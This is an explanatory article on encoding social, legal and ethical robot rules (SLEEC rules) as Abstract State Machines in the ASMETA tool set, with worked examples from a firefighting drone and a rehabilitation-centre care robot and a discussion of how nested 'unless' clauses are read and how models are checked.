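# Abstract State Machines for Checking and Executing Ethical Rules in Robots

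## Normative robot rules and Abstract State Machines

An Abstract State Machine (ASM) is a mathematical model of a process that moves from one state to the next by fixed rules. It is precise enough for proofs, and a computer can run it. Since the 1990s, engineers have used ASMs to describe programming languages, processors and network protocols. In 2026, six researchers in Italy and Germany applied them to the social, legal and ethical rules that a robot should follow around people. They write the rules as an ASM, check the model for mistakes, and then run it alongside the robot to determine what the robot must do.

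Normative rules for robots start out as principles, which are too general to act on. For example, a robot in a care home should respect the residents' dignity. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) spells out what dignity involves in adult care. It includes privacy, on the legal side, and helping people to move about, on the empathetic side. Privacy seems to be a reason to close a resident's door, but the paper's example of helping people to move about is leaving doors open. An engineer told only that the robot must respect dignity, or even privacy, still does not know whether it should close the door.

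Townsend and colleagues therefore put a layer of rules between principles and actions. People who know the setting work out in advance what a principle requires of the robot there and write it down as rules. Townsend and colleagues insist that this step is "never mechanical" and "always involves judgement".

A rule in plain English is an improvement, but engineers can do little with it. A computer cannot execute it, so they cannot test it on a few hundred situations. They also cannot prove that it never conflicts with another rule. Testing and proof both require the rule to have a fixed form and an exact meaning.

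### The form of a SLEEC rule

The form also comes from Townsend and colleagues, who call the result a SLEEC rule, after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms behind it. A SLEEC rule starts with a default rule, which consists of a triggering condition and the obligation it normally creates. Any number of hedge clauses can follow, each beginning with "unless" and replacing the obligation when its own condition holds. Some papers call a hedge clause a defeater.

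De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime*, illustrate this with a firefighting drone. The drone looks for fires with a thermal camera, sends video to remote operators and sprays water until human firefighters arrive. One of its rules goes like this:

```
WHEN cameraStart THEN soundAlarm
UNLESS personNearby IN WHICH CASE goHome
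UNLESS temperature > 35.0
```

When an operator starts the camera, the drone has to sound its loudspeaker alarm. If a person is nearby it has to fly home instead, because it is antisocial to blast an alarm at someone who is probably a firefighter. But if the temperature is above 35 °C, which the authors take as evidence of a fire close by, the rule imposes no obligation at all, and the drone carries on with whatever its ordinary mission software has planned. Once the camera has started there are four cases:

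| Person nearby | Temperature | Obligation |
|---|---|---|
| no | 35 °C or less | sound the alarm |
| yes | 35 °C or less | go home |
| yes | above 35 °C | none |
| no | above 35 °C | unclear from the wording |

The English rule does not settle the case in the last row. The same six researchers also wrote a longer paper, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, and in both papers they explain that the last hedge clause takes priority over the others. If that means the last clause whose condition is true, then heat alone cancels the alarm, even with nobody around. The heat clause can also be read as an exception to the exception, which matters only when someone is nearby, so in an empty street the alarm sounds. The abstract examples used to explain the priority order don't decide between these readings, because the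 first hedge condition is true in all of them. In the formal version of the drone rule, the alarm sounds. That is surely the better outcome with a fire close by and no one to startle, but a reader could not have known it from the English sentence.

Each obligation corresponds to something the robot can do, such as flying home. The rules limit how the robot carries out its mission and leave the choice of mission to other software. They should reflect values that a society recognises, so they leave out the private preferences of individual users. The longer paper by De Sanctis and colleagues adds time limits and a scope, which can restrict a rule to mealtimes, for example. Some of the drone's rules have time limits too. One gives it two seconds to sound the alarm and another keeps it from going home for five minutes afterwards, according to the project page of GSSI Robotics, the group at the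 Gran Sasso Science Institute in L'Aquila where four of the six authors work.

### What an Abstract State Machine is

A state of an ASM is a first-order structure, which is a non-empty set of objects together with functions on them. In *A Logic for Abstract State Machines*, Stärk and Nanchen (2001) write |A| for the set of objects in a structure A, and each function name f with n arguments stands for a function from |A|ⁿ to |A|. Properties and relations are treated as functions whose value is true or false. In *Evolving Algebras 1993*, Gurevich (1995) adds a special object, *undef*, for places where a function has no proper value.

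For the drone, the objects include numbers, truth values and the drone's capabilities. The function `temperature` takes no arguments, and its value at some moment might be 21.0. The function `outObligation`, which De Sanctis and colleagues use in their model, takes a capability and has the value true when the rules currently require that capability.

A location is a function together with particular arguments, and it holds one value in each state. For example, `outObligation(goHome)` and `outObligation(soundAlarm)` are different locations. Börger, in *The Abstract State Machines Method for High-Level System Design and Analysis*, suggests thinking of a location as a table entry or as an array variable in a program. *AsmetaF* (2018), a paper on a tool for simplifying ASM models, describes a state as a set of pairs, each made up of a location and its value.

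What changes the state is a finite list of rules. The basic kind is a guarded update:

```
if condition then f(t1, ..., tn) := t
```

The condition is called the guard. The terms t1 to tn pick out the location, and t gives its new value. In each step, the machine does the following:

1. It evaluates every guard in the current state.
2. For each rule whose guard is true, it works out the location and the new value, again in the current state. The result is an update, a triple (f, a, b), meaning that f should have the value b at the arguments a.
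3. It collects all these updates into one update set U.
4. It checks that U is consistent. U is consistent if, whenever (f, a, b) and (f, a, c) both belong to it, b = c.
5. It fires U, carrying out all the updates at once. In the new state f has the value b at a for every (f, a, b) in U, and every other location keeps the value it had.

A run is the sequence of states S₀, S₁, S₂, … that the machine reaches by repeating this step from an initial state S₀. *An Introduction to Abstract State Machines* (Glässer, Gotzhein and Prinz, 2003) points out that the order of the rules makes no difference because all the updates happen together. Gurevich had called such a group of rules a "sequence", but noted at the proofreading stage that "block" would be a better word.

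A static function never changes. The others are dynamic and are classified mainly by who may write to them. The environment sets monitored functions, which the rules can only read; for the drone, these are the camera command, the presence of a person and the temperature. The rules both read and write controlled functions, which serve as the machine's memory. The rules also write output functions, which hold the obligations, for the environment to read. Both the rules and the environment may write shared functions. Derived functions get their values from other functions by a fixed definition.

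The model gets all its information about the world from the monitored functions. If the drone's person detector misses a firefighter behind a wall, `personNearby` is false, and the machine will compute the wrong obligation even though it applies its rules correctly.

A finite state machine is a special case of an ASM. Börger writes one as an ASM with three locations, for the input, the control state and the output, each with a finite set of possible values. In general, an ASM may have any number of locations, with values of any type, and at each step it fires every rule whose guard is true, whereas a finite state machine executes one instruction. The difference matters little for a single drone rule. Its three yes-or-no facts make eight situations, which a finite state machine could handle if another component first converted the temperature to a yes or a no. The difference matters more when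 the rules compare numbers, or when the robot has to store something about each of twenty patients, because a finite state machine needs a separate control state for every combination it has to store.

### Two steps worked by hand

The examples below use the notation of AsmetaL, the language of the ASMETA tool set. *ASMETA tool set for rigorous system design* (Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues, 2024) describes ASMETA as an open-source collection of tools for writing, simulating and checking ASMs, generating program code from them, and running them alongside a working system. The project began in 2004 because the lack of tools had made people sceptical that ASMs were useful in practice.

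Suppose that `a` holds 3 and `b` holds 7, and that the machine executes this block, where `par` means "in parallel":

```
par
  a := b
  b := a
endpar
```

There are no guards, so both rules apply. The machine reads both right-hand sides in the current state, where `b` is 7 and `a` is 3. The update set is {(a, 7), (b, 3)}, with the empty argument lists omitted. It is consistent because no location occurs twice. Firing it swaps the values, so `a` holds 7 and `b` holds 3. An ordinary program that ran the two lines in order would put 7 into `a` and then copy that 7 back into `b`, losing the 3.

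Now take a much simplified drone with a single location for its siren:

```
par
  if cameraStart then siren := on endif
  if personNearby then siren := off endif
endpar
```

If the camera starts in an empty street, the update set is {(siren, on)} and all is well. If a person walks past while the camera is off, it is {(siren, off)}, and that is fine too. But if the camera starts while a person is nearby, both guards are true, and the update set is {(siren, on), (siren, off)}. This is an inconsistent update: two rules give different values to the same location in the same step. Each line is sensible by itself, and the trouble appears only in some states, so a few trial runs could easily miss it. (Two rules that both set the siren to `on` would do no harm. They produce the same update, and a set contains it only once.)

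Views on what the machine should do after such a clash have changed over time. In an early tutorial, Gurevich had it pick one of the competing values at random. His 1993 guide has it change nothing and continue from the same state, and Glässer and colleagues follow him. Gurevich thought it reasonable to signal a clash somehow, but he left this to the programmer. For Stärk and Nanchen, the run ends at the clash, and in ASMETA, as Bombarda and colleagues explain, execution stops with an error. The ASMETA convention seems safer for a robot, at least during testing. A machine that changed nothing without reporting an error would leave the siren as it was, and the developers might never learn that two rules had conflicted.

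One can also rule out a clash beforehand. Stärk and Nanchen define a formula, Con(R), which is true exactly when the rule R yields a consistent update set, and they give axioms for proving it. Their logic can express statements about single steps but not about whole runs. Single steps are enough to rule out a clash, provided that the proof covers every state the machine can reach.

Putting the siren rules in order of precedence fixes them: if a person is nearby, the robot switches the siren off; otherwise, if the camera has started, it switches the siren on. At most one branch can then apply. A hedge clause orders the cases in a SLEEC rule in the same way, so SLEEC rules and Abstract State Machines fit together fairly naturally.

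In the 2026 encoding, contradictory duties generally don't produce inconsistent updates. Suppose one rule requires the drone to sound the alarm and another requires it to go home. The first sets `outObligation(soundAlarm)` to true, and the second sets `outObligation(goHome)` to true. These are different locations, so the update set is consistent and the machine keeps running, even though the drone may be unable to fulfil both obligations. Finding a conflict, in the sense of rules that a robot cannot all obey in some situation, requires a separate check.

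### How the two came together

Gurevich's guide goes back to a summer school on the island of Lipari in 1993. He called his machines "evolving algebras", but the name changed soon after publication because, according to a footnote, "some clients were spooked by 'algebra'". Egon Börger and Robert Stärk set out the engineering method in a textbook in 2003. Townsend and colleagues published their process for deriving SLEEC rules in 2022, and other groups then translated such rules into several formal logics to check them.

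The step to ASMs came in April 2026, when De Sanctis and colleagues presented the process and the drone example at a conference in Rio de Janeiro. They said they chose ASMs mainly because an ASM is executable and suits use as a runtime model, which is a formal model that runs alongside the working system on current data. The longer paper, with an assistive robot in a rehabilitation centre, dates from the same month. *Specification and Analysis of Ethical Requirements in Autonomous Systems using Abstract State Machines* (Scandurra, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2026) covers the analysis of the rules. All three papers have the same six authors, one of whom, Patrizia Scandurra, also helps to develop ASMETA. This is normal for a method in its first year, but it means that hardly anyone without a stake in the approach has tried it yet.

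Their evidence has to answer three separate questions, and a good answer to one of them does not help with the others.

No proof can fully establish that a model is equivalent to the written rule, because an English sentence has no exact meaning to compare the model with. Börger relies on domain experts and designers to inspect the model and try it out in simulation, and he reports from experience that people without a computer science education can read ASMs. Mistakes still occur, even in short models. One example is in *Transition Rules*, a page of ASMETA's official documentation. According to the explanation there, a model of a few lines increases a counter whenever the user's input is greater than 10, but the code tests the counter instead of the input. An input of 50 therefore leaves the counter unchanged if the counter is at 10 or less. Anyone who ran the model from a low count would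 notice the mistake within a step or two, which is a fair argument for executable models.

The Abstract State Machine's output is only a value in a location. For the robot to do what the model requires, other software has to read the sensors in time, pass their values to the model, and turn `outObligation(goHome)` into a flight home before the situation changes. Experiments in simulation and on real robots can test whether this happens.

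A rule can be wrong even when the model is faultless and the robot follows the rule perfectly. The drone rule treats any reading above 35 °C as a sign of fire. On a summer afternoon at 36 °C, with a bystander next to the drone and nothing burning, it would release the drone from its duty to go home. Townsend and colleagues leave judgements about whether a rule is right to the people who write the rules, together with those the rules affect, and they expect that some disagreements will never be resolved.

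## Translating a rule into an Abstract State Machine

The drone rule has only two exceptions and no time limit, so it shows only part of the translation. The longer paper by De Sanctis and colleagues describes a fuller case, in which a humanoid robot works in a rehabilitation centre with patients who have diabetes and must follow a strict diet and a training programme. The robot shows them exercises on a tablet, counts their repetitions with its camera, reminds them to eat and calls staff if something goes wrong. Each patient wears a smartwatch that sends heart rate, activity and glucose trends only to the robot.

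The authors call this scenario AssistiveCareRobot. Its ruleset has nine rules:

| When they apply | Rules | What they govern |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training | S1, S1a, S1b | greeting the patient, and whether to close the door in a warm room |
| Training | S2, S2a | patients who pause or complain of being tired |
| Any time | S3, S4 | requests for a patient's data, and for food between meals |
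| Mealtime | S5, S6 | patients who aren't ready to eat, or who want food outside their diet |

Rule S2 tells the robot what to do when a patient pauses during training. In shortened form it reads:

```
SCOPE training time
IF patient not exercising    THEN show next exercise AFTER 1 minute
UNLESS too few repetitions   IN WHICH CASE encourage patient
UNLESS already encouraged    IN WHICH CASE ask patient via the tablet
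UNLESS physical problems     IN WHICH CASE announce suspension AND alert nurse
```

Each clause is annotated with the ethical principles it serves and those it sacrifices. For example, asking the patient via the tablet serves autonomy and dignity but sacrifices some beneficence, because the patient may choose to stop training. These annotations are not part of the ASM, which contains only the conditions and the obligations.

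### Inputs and outputs

The encoding follows *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2024), which translates SLEEC rules into classical logic. De Sanctis and Inverardi worked on both that paper and the 2026 one. The encoding begins by sorting the statements in a rule into facts that the robot senses and obligations to act. This step also exposes ambiguous words. In a nursing-home rule about curtains, for example, the user "tells" the robot to open them and the robot "tells" the user why it will not. The first "tells" is a request and the second is an announcement, so they need different names in the formal version.

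The ASM represents sensed facts as monitored functions. S2 uses `userExercising` and `fewerExerciseRepetitions`, each of which is either true or false. Software outside the ASM compares the camera's count of repetitions with the training plan and supplies the second value. Some conditions need a number before a computer can evaluate them. The English rule in S1 gives no temperature for a "too warm" room, so somebody had to choose one, and the model uses 26 °C or more. The condition "already encouraged" depends on what the robot did earlier, so some part of the software has to remember this from one step to the next.

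For outputs, the model has a set of capabilities, such as `showNextExercise` and `alertNurse`. The static function `id` gives each capability an identifier, which `outObligation` takes as its argument. The location for alerting a nurse is therefore `outObligation(id(alertNurse))`.

A utility rule, `r_setObligation`, writes to these locations. For example, `r_setObligation[alertNurse]` sets the location for alerting a nurse to true. When a clause requires two things at once, as the last clause of S2 does, the model uses two calls in a parallel block.

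The call `r_setObligation[showNextExercise, AFTER, 1, MINUTE]` expresses the one-minute rest in S2. A second output function, `outConstraint`, records the timing. Its value has four parts: the kind of constraint (`AFTER` or `WITHIN`), a number, a unit of time, and a fallback capability. `AFTER` delays an obligation, while `WITHIN` sets a deadline, with an `OTHERWISE` part that names what the robot must do if it misses the deadline. For example, rule S5 gives the robot five minutes to wake a sleeping patient gently and otherwise requires it to alert a nurse.

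### Choosing one obligation

With the inputs and outputs in place, the whole of S2 fits into one call:

```
rule r_Rule2 = r_SLEEC[
    isTrainingTime(timeOfDay) and not userExercising, <<r_showNextExercise>>,
    fewerExerciseRepetitions, <<r_encourage>>,
    userEncouraged,           <<r_askUserIntent>>,
    userPhysicalIssues,       <<r_notifySessionEndAndAlert>>]
```

`r_SLEEC` is what De Sanctis and colleagues call a rule constructor. They keep it in a library that every ruleset can import. Its arguments come in pairs, a condition followed by the rule that sets the matching obligation. The double angle brackets hand that rule over without executing it, and `r_SLEEC` then executes at most one of the four. Written out with shorter names, where `pause` stands for the first condition, the call amounts to this:

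```
if pause and not tooFew                              then show next exercise
else if pause and tooFew and not encouraged          then encourage
else if pause and tooFew and encouraged and not hurt then ask patient
else if pause and tooFew and encouraged and hurt     then suspend and alert
```

No two of these guards can be true together, because in any pair of lines the upper one negates a condition that the lower one requires. The guards also cover every case in which the patient has paused, so exactly one obligation results. Because the guards exclude one another, "else" is not strictly necessary, and the lines could be in any order.

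The first condition includes the rule's scope, joined by `and`. Because `pause` occurs in all four guards, this one addition also switches off the hedge clauses outside training time.

According to De Sanctis and colleagues, a compiler can produce the AsmetaL text from written SLEEC rules. This avoids copying errors, but people still have to decide what each condition means and which sensor can establish it.

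### One step of the whole ruleset

At every step the machine executes a main rule, which first calls `r_Reset` to clear the output locations and then fires all the SLEEC rules in one parallel block. Without the reset, an obligation to alert the nurse would remain in force even after the nurse had come and left.

The reset also has to come first. If it were inside the parallel block, it would clear a location in the same step in which a SLEEC rule set it to true, causing an inconsistent update. AsmetaL therefore needs both parallel and sequential blocks. *An Efficient Solution for Model Checking Abstract State Machine Using Bogor* (2014) lists `par` for rules that run in parallel and `seq` for rules that run one after another. In a sequential block, the later rule starts from the state the earlier one produced, and its values replace the earlier ones.

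Suppose a patient stops after six of ten repetitions. `userExercising` is false, `fewerExerciseRepetitions` is true, and the other two conditions are false. The machine clears its outputs and evaluates the guards of S2. The second guard is true, so the robot has to encourage the patient. The patient stays seated. At the next step, `userEncouraged` is also true, so the robot has to ask, via the tablet, whether the patient would like a longer rest or some water. If the patient now reports a painful knee, all four conditions hold. The machine sets two locations to true, one to announce that the session is suspended and one to alert the nurse.

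If the patient instead completes all ten repetitions and then reports the painful knee, `fewerExerciseRepetitions` is false, so the first guard is true and the other three are false. The ASM rule then requires the robot to show the next exercise after a minute, even though the patient is in pain and the English rule has a clause about physical problems.

### Two readings of "unless"

This result follows from the general form of the guards. Let C0 be the triggering condition, O0 the obligation it normally creates, and let the hedge clauses have conditions C1 to Cn and obligations O1 to On. `r_SLEEC` applies them as follows:

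```
Oi applies if C0 ∧ C1 ∧ ... ∧ Ci ∧ ¬C(i+1)      (for i < n)
On applies if C0 ∧ C1 ∧ ... ∧ Cn
```

In the nested reading, each "unless" is an exception to the exception before it, so a hedge clause applies only if the conditions of all the earlier hedge clauses also hold.

Many people would probably read such a rule differently. They would go down the list and take the last "unless" whose condition is true, whatever the earlier conditions are. On this last-true reading the guard is:

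```
Oi applies if C0 ∧ Ci ∧ ¬C(i+1) ∧ ... ∧ ¬Cn
```

The two readings are the same when a rule has one hedge clause. With more, they give the same clause only if all the true hedge conditions come before all the false ones in the list. When C0 holds, n hedge conditions have 2ⁿ combinations of truth values, and n + 1 of these follow that order. The readings therefore give different clauses in the other 2ⁿ − n − 1 combinations, which is one out of four for the drone rule and four out of eight for S2.

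Troquard and colleagues adopt the nested reading. Most of their argument concerns the meaning of a single "unless". It is tempting to take "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" to mean that she attends if and only if she isn't in Rome. But a speaker can add that she may join remotely from Rome, and there is no contradiction. So the sentence only means that if Ana is not in Rome, she attends. Troquard and colleagues take this definition from the logician W. V. O. Quine. The words "in which case" then add what happens if the exception holds:

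```
φ UNLESS ψ IN WHICH CASE χ   means   (¬ψ → φ) ∧ (ψ → χ)
```

The drone's heat clause has no "in which case" part, and De Sanctis and colleagues encode it with `r_skip`, a rule that changes nothing.

A rule with several hedge clauses also needs brackets. Troquard and colleagues put them around everything to the right of each "in which case". For two hedge clauses, their translation runs:

```
C0 → (O0 UNLESS C1 IN WHICH CASE (O1 UNLESS C2 IN WHICH CASE O2))
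C0 → [(¬C1 → O0) ∧ (C1 → [(¬C2 → O1) ∧ (C2 → O2)])]
(C0 ∧ ¬C1 → O0) ∧ (C0 ∧ C1 ∧ ¬C2 → O1) ∧ (C0 ∧ C1 ∧ C2 → O2)
```

The last line has exactly the guards of `r_SLEEC`. But one can also group the rule from the left, so that the second "unless" applies to everything before it:

```
C0 → ((O0 UNLESS C1 IN WHICH CASE O1) UNLESS C2 IN WHICH CASE O2)
(C0 ∧ ¬C1 ∧ ¬C2 → O0) ∧ (C0 ∧ C1 ∧ ¬C2 → O1) ∧ (C0 ∧ C2 → O2)
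```

That is the last-true reading, which uses the same definition of "unless". Troquard and colleagues mention this grouping in a footnote as "a possible alternative". Their linguistic argument is convincing for a single exception, but it does not determine where the brackets go.

Their main example, the nursing-home rule, doesn't help to decide between the readings either. If the user asks, the robot opens the curtains, unless the user is undressed, in which case it refuses and explains why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens them. The readings pick different clauses only for a user who is dressed and highly distressed. The default rule then applies on the nested reading and the distress clause on the last-true reading, but the robot opens the curtains either way. Troquard and colleagues work through this case and get the sensible answer, but the other bracketing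 would have given the same one.

Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) formalize the last-true reading in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*. They define a language for SLEEC rules and translate it into a process algebra, a notation for the sequences of events that a system allows. Their definition checks the hedge clauses from last to first, stops at the first true condition it reaches, and applies that clause's response.

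They are also the source of the drone rule, so the two translations of it can be compared directly. Their translation first tests whether the temperature exceeds 35 °C. If it does, the rule imposes nothing, whether or not anyone is nearby. For a drone in an empty street at 40 °C, the ASM therefore requires the alarm, while the process algebra requires nothing.

Getir Yaman and colleagues explain the heat clause by saying that a nearby fire outweighs the concern about filming a bystander, so the drone may then use its camera freely. They don't argue for their order of evaluation in general, but it fits the idea that a later consideration overrides the earlier ones. Anyone who wants the nested reading can use the language's curly brackets to make a hedge clause apply to one particular response. The lawyers, ethicists and other specialists who helped to design the language strongly preferred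 chains of "unless" to if-then-else because they found the chains easier to read. The chains may well be easier to read, but if-then-else would have shown which reading was meant.

De Sanctis and colleagues use the nested reading in their code, but their remark that the last clause takes priority suggests the other reading. GSSI Robotics' *Ethics Assurance Process*, a web page about the project, states that "the last true hedge takes precedence" a few lines above the nested code. Someone who checked a ruleset against that explanation alone would pick a different clause from the one the software picks in every case with a gap, and could be wrong about what the robot will do.

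### What the nested reading does to patients

De Sanctis and colleagues say the nested order in S2 is deliberate because the robot's response should be proportionate. The robot first encourages the patient, and only then asks and considers physical problems, so it doesn't suspend a session when the patient merely lacks motivation. They add that the software for the robot's main mission, rather than the SLEEC rules, should handle severe physical problems.

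Gradual escalation makes sense for a patient who stops early, but it doesn't help one who finishes all ten repetitions and then reports a painful knee, because the rule never reaches its clause on physical problems. That patient depends entirely on the mission software. But in the design by De Sanctis and colleagues, tasks from the SLEEC rules override tasks the robot had already planned, so an obligation to show the next exercise might displace the mission software's reaction to an injury. Developers who rely on the mission software to handle injuries have to prevent this.

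Rule S5 raises the same problem at mealtimes. If the patient isn't ready to eat, the robot reminds them. If they are asleep, it wakes them gently, with the five-minute deadline described above. If they are in REM sleep, the stage in which most vivid dreams occur, it lets them sleep and informs a nurse. And if they are at risk of hypoglycaemia, which is dangerously low blood sugar, it alerts a nurse. The table assumes that it is mealtime and the patient isn't ready:

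| Asleep | REM sleep | At risk | Nested reading | Last-true reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | remind to eat | remind to eat |
| no | no | yes | remind to eat | alert nurse |
| no | yes | no | remind to eat | let sleep, inform nurse |
| no | yes | yes | remind to eat | alert nurse |
| yes | no | no | wake within 5 minutes, otherwise alert nurse | wake within 5 minutes, otherwise alert nurse |
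| yes | no | yes | wake within 5 minutes, otherwise alert nurse | alert nurse |
| yes | yes | no | let sleep, inform nurse | let sleep, inform nurse |
| yes | yes | yes | alert nurse | alert nurse |

Nobody is in REM sleep while awake, so the third and fourth rows can arise only from a sensor error. The readings of the rule therefore differ in two real situations, and the patient is at risk in both. On the nested reading, the robot alerts the nurse immediately only if an at-risk patient is in REM sleep. If the patient is in another stage of sleep, the robot alerts the nurse after five minutes at the earliest, and only if it has failed to wake the patient. If the patient is awake, the robot reminds them to eat.

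The nested version can be defended even here. A patient whose blood sugar is falling needs food, and reminding or waking them is a way of getting them to eat. Only the REM clause lets a patient sleep through a meal, so it most needs an exception for hypoglycaemia. On this view the rule is coherent, but it still doesn't cover a patient who is awake, at risk and ignoring the reminders, perhaps because low blood sugar has made them confused. De Sanctis and colleagues say the last clause is meant to minimise the harm of hypoglycaemia, and that harm doesn't depend on the stage of sleep. The robot can also alert staff when the smartwatch data look abnormal, so the mission software may catch such a patient, although rule S5 does not guarantee it.

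Changing the order of the clauses would not repair the rule. On the nested reading, the hypoglycaemia clause would have to come first to apply to an awake patient at risk. But the clauses about sleep would then apply only to patients at risk, and the robot would remind all other sleeping patients to eat. A separate rule requiring the robot to alert the nurse if the patient is at risk of hypoglycaemia would work on either reading. Since all the rules fire in parallel, this obligation would be added to whatever S5 requires.

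The two readings also agree whenever each condition can be true only if the one before it is true. REM sleep implies sleep, so the middle of S5 causes no trouble in practice. But the risk of hypoglycaemia doesn't imply REM sleep, and a painful knee doesn't imply that the robot has already encouraged anyone, so the readings may differ there. Rule authors can check for this without knowing logic, by asking whether each "unless" condition could be true while an earlier one is false. If it could, they need to find out which reading the software uses.

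### Delays, prohibitions and suspended rules

In the process algebra used by Getir Yaman and colleagues, the model itself keeps track of time limits. A special event called *tock* marks each second. If a rule allows two seconds to sound an alarm and otherwise requires the drone to go home, the duty to go home takes over after two tocks. The ASM only stores a time limit as a value in `outConstraint`. Other software has to read that value and start a timer, which the prototype on the humanoid robot does not yet do.

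This division leaves some cases for the other software to handle. Suppose a patient pauses, the machine outputs the duty to show the next exercise after a minute, and the patient resumes exercising after thirty seconds. The machine clears the duty at its next step, but the timer is still running. The software that started the timer has to cancel it, or the next exercise will appear in the middle of a set.

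The separate locations of `outObligation` help avoid inconsistent updates, but timing can still cause them. If one rule required the robot to alert a nurse after one minute and another after ten, both would set the same location of `outObligation` to true, which is harmless. But they would give different values to the same location of `outConstraint`, making the update inconsistent.

S5 prohibits the robot from waking a patient in REM sleep. If the output location for waking is not true, no rule requires the robot to wake the patient, but the mission software might still have it do so. For the curtains, Troquard and colleagues use two variables, one for the obligation to open them and one for the obligation not to. Getir Yaman and colleagues require every prohibition to have a time limit, because otherwise a single trigger would block the action permanently.

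Scandurra and colleagues extended the language further in the paper they presented in Tokyo in May 2026. According to its abstract, they formally define the meaning of the SLEEC language in terms of ASMs and add two constructs, a response delay (`AFTER` in S2) and an "unless–until" clause that suspends a rule for a time.

An ordinary "unless" suspends a rule only while its condition is true. An "unless–until" clause, going by its name and purpose, has one condition that starts the suspension and another that ends it. Suppose a doctor tells a patient to fast before a blood test. The robot should stop reminding the patient to eat when the doctor gives the instruction, and start again when a nurse has taken the blood. An "unless–until" clause would need only those two events, whereas with an ordinary "unless", some other program would have to keep a "fasting" input true for the whole period.

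A suspension of this kind needs memory, because the current sensor readings may not show that the rule is off during the hours between the two events. An ASM can store the suspension in a controlled function. The reset at the start of the main rule would not erase it, since `r_Reset` clears only the outputs.

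## Checking the model for conflicts, redundancy and dead clauses

Engineers can check an Abstract State Machine for mistakes before they connect it to a robot. They look above all for conflicts, meaning rules that the robot cannot all obey in some situation. They also look for redundant rules, which the robot already satisfies by obeying the others, and dead clauses, which never apply in any state the machine can reach. Redundant rules mostly make the ruleset harder to maintain, but a dead clause is worse because someone may have written it to protect a patient, which it fails to do.

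In their conference paper, De Sanctis and colleagues claim that analysing the model with ASMETA ensures consistency, correctness, completeness and minimality. How much of that is true depends on which tools one runs. In the longer paper, De Sanctis and colleagues name random simulation, invariant checking and automatic model review as the checks they rely on, and leave out the details of the analysis. Bombarda and colleagues describe these checks and several others:

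| Check | What the engineer supplies | What the tool reports | What a clean result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive simulation | the model, and inputs typed in at each step | the update set and the next state | no fault in the steps tried |
| Random simulation | the model | the same, for inputs the tool picks | no fault in the steps tried |
| Scenario | the model, and a script of inputs and expected values | PASS or FAIL | the model gave the expected values in that script |
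| Invariant checking in simulation | the model, and formulas that must always be true | the violated formula and the update set that caused it | the formulas were true in every state visited |
| Model review | a finite model | violations of seven general properties | a proof that the model has these properties |
| Model checking | a finite model, and formulas about its runs | "true", or a counterexample | a proof of these formulas for the model |

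Even a proof concerns only the model, not the English rule behind it.

### Running the model

In interactive mode, the simulator prompts the user for the value of each monitored function it needs, computes one step and prints the result. An engineer who entered the patient with ten finished repetitions and a painful knee would see at once that rule S2 requires the next exercise, but the engineer would have to think of that patient first.

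In random mode, the simulator draws the inputs from their possible values, so finding a fault no longer depends on someone imagining the inputs that trigger it. Suppose a fault appears only when ten yes-or-no inputs all have particular values. If both values of each input are equally likely, a single step finds the fault with probability 1/1024, and 1,000 independent steps miss it with probability (1023/1024)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 38%. With 10,000 steps, the probability of missing it is below one in 10,000. A random run therefore needs to be long to give quite good evidence about faults that depend only on the current inputs.

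The simulator detects only some faults automatically. It stops at an inconsistent update and reports the location and the two conflicting values. Bombarda and colleagues demonstrate this on a smart pillbox, whose drawers light up when a pill is due, by deleting one condition from the rule that marks a pill as due. If the patient then takes the pill while its deadline signal is still on, one rule sets the mark to true and another sets it to false, and the simulator reports the clash. If the robot behaves badly without causing an inconsistent update, a person has to notice it in the printout. An animator shows the same information in tables and can save a session as a scenario.

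A scenario is a script that sets inputs, runs steps and checks values. For S2, a scenario could set the inputs for a patient who has stopped early, run one step, and check that the location for encouraging the patient is true. Engineers can rerun all their scenarios whenever they change a rule, and the tool can record which rules the scenarios exercised.

Scenarios could also expose the two readings of "unless". A nurse who has never seen the code would probably expect the robot to suspend the session for the patient with the painful knee. A scenario with that expectation would return FAIL. If an engineer instead derived the expected value from the nested guards, the scenario would return PASS and the disagreement would go unnoticed.

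### Covering every state

A model checker examines all the states a model can reach. ASMETA translates the ASM and formulas in temporal logic into the input language of NuSMV, an existing model checker. Temporal logic describes what happens over a run. For example, AG φ means φ is true in every reachable state, and AF φ means φ eventually becomes true on every run.

For the pillbox, Bombarda and colleagues prove that at most one light is on at a time. They also check the formula "whenever the pill in drawer 1 falls due, its light eventually comes on" and find that it is false. In the counterexample, the pills in drawers 1 and 2 fall due together, the light for drawer 2 comes on, and the light for drawer 1 never does. A sequence of states like this is often more useful than just knowing that the formula is false, because an engineer can replay it and see where things went wrong.

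The nine rules for the care robot mention about 22 yes-or-no facts besides the time of day, if "too warm" counts as a single fact. That makes about four million combinations, which is too many to try by hand but not many for a model checker. Numbers are harder to check because NuSMV cannot handle infinite domains, so the drone's temperature needs a finite range or a yes-or-no replacement. A related model checker, nuXmv, accepts infinite domains, but in 2024 Bombarda and colleagues described its integration with ASMETA as unfinished and unstable.

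The published encoding contains no clock, although GSSI Robotics' *SLEEC@run.time*, the project's summary of its process, lists "timing feasibility" among the things the analyses check. A model checker can prove that the machine outputs a five-minute deadline for waking a patient, but checking whether the robot can meet that deadline would require adding a model of time and of how long the robot takes.

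### Properties that every model should have

With model review, the engineer does not have to write formulas. Arcaini, Gargantini and Riccobene, in *Automatic Review of Abstract State Machines by Meta-Property Verification* (2010), define seven "meta-properties" that any good ASM should have, regardless of what it models. The method first computes a firing condition, RFC(R), for every rule R in the model by collecting the conditions on the path from the main rule to R. For the duty to encourage a patient in S2, the firing condition is that the patient has paused, has done too few repetitions and has not yet been encouraged.

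Two operators then express the properties. Always(φ) means that φ is true in every state reachable from any initial state. Sometime(φ) means that φ is true in at least one state reachable from at least one initial state. The three most relevant to a SLEEC ruleset are:

```
MP1   Always( (RFC(R1) ∧ RFC(R2) ∧ a1 = a2) → t1 = t2 )
MP2   Always( RFC(R) → c )
MP3   Sometime( RFC(R) )
```

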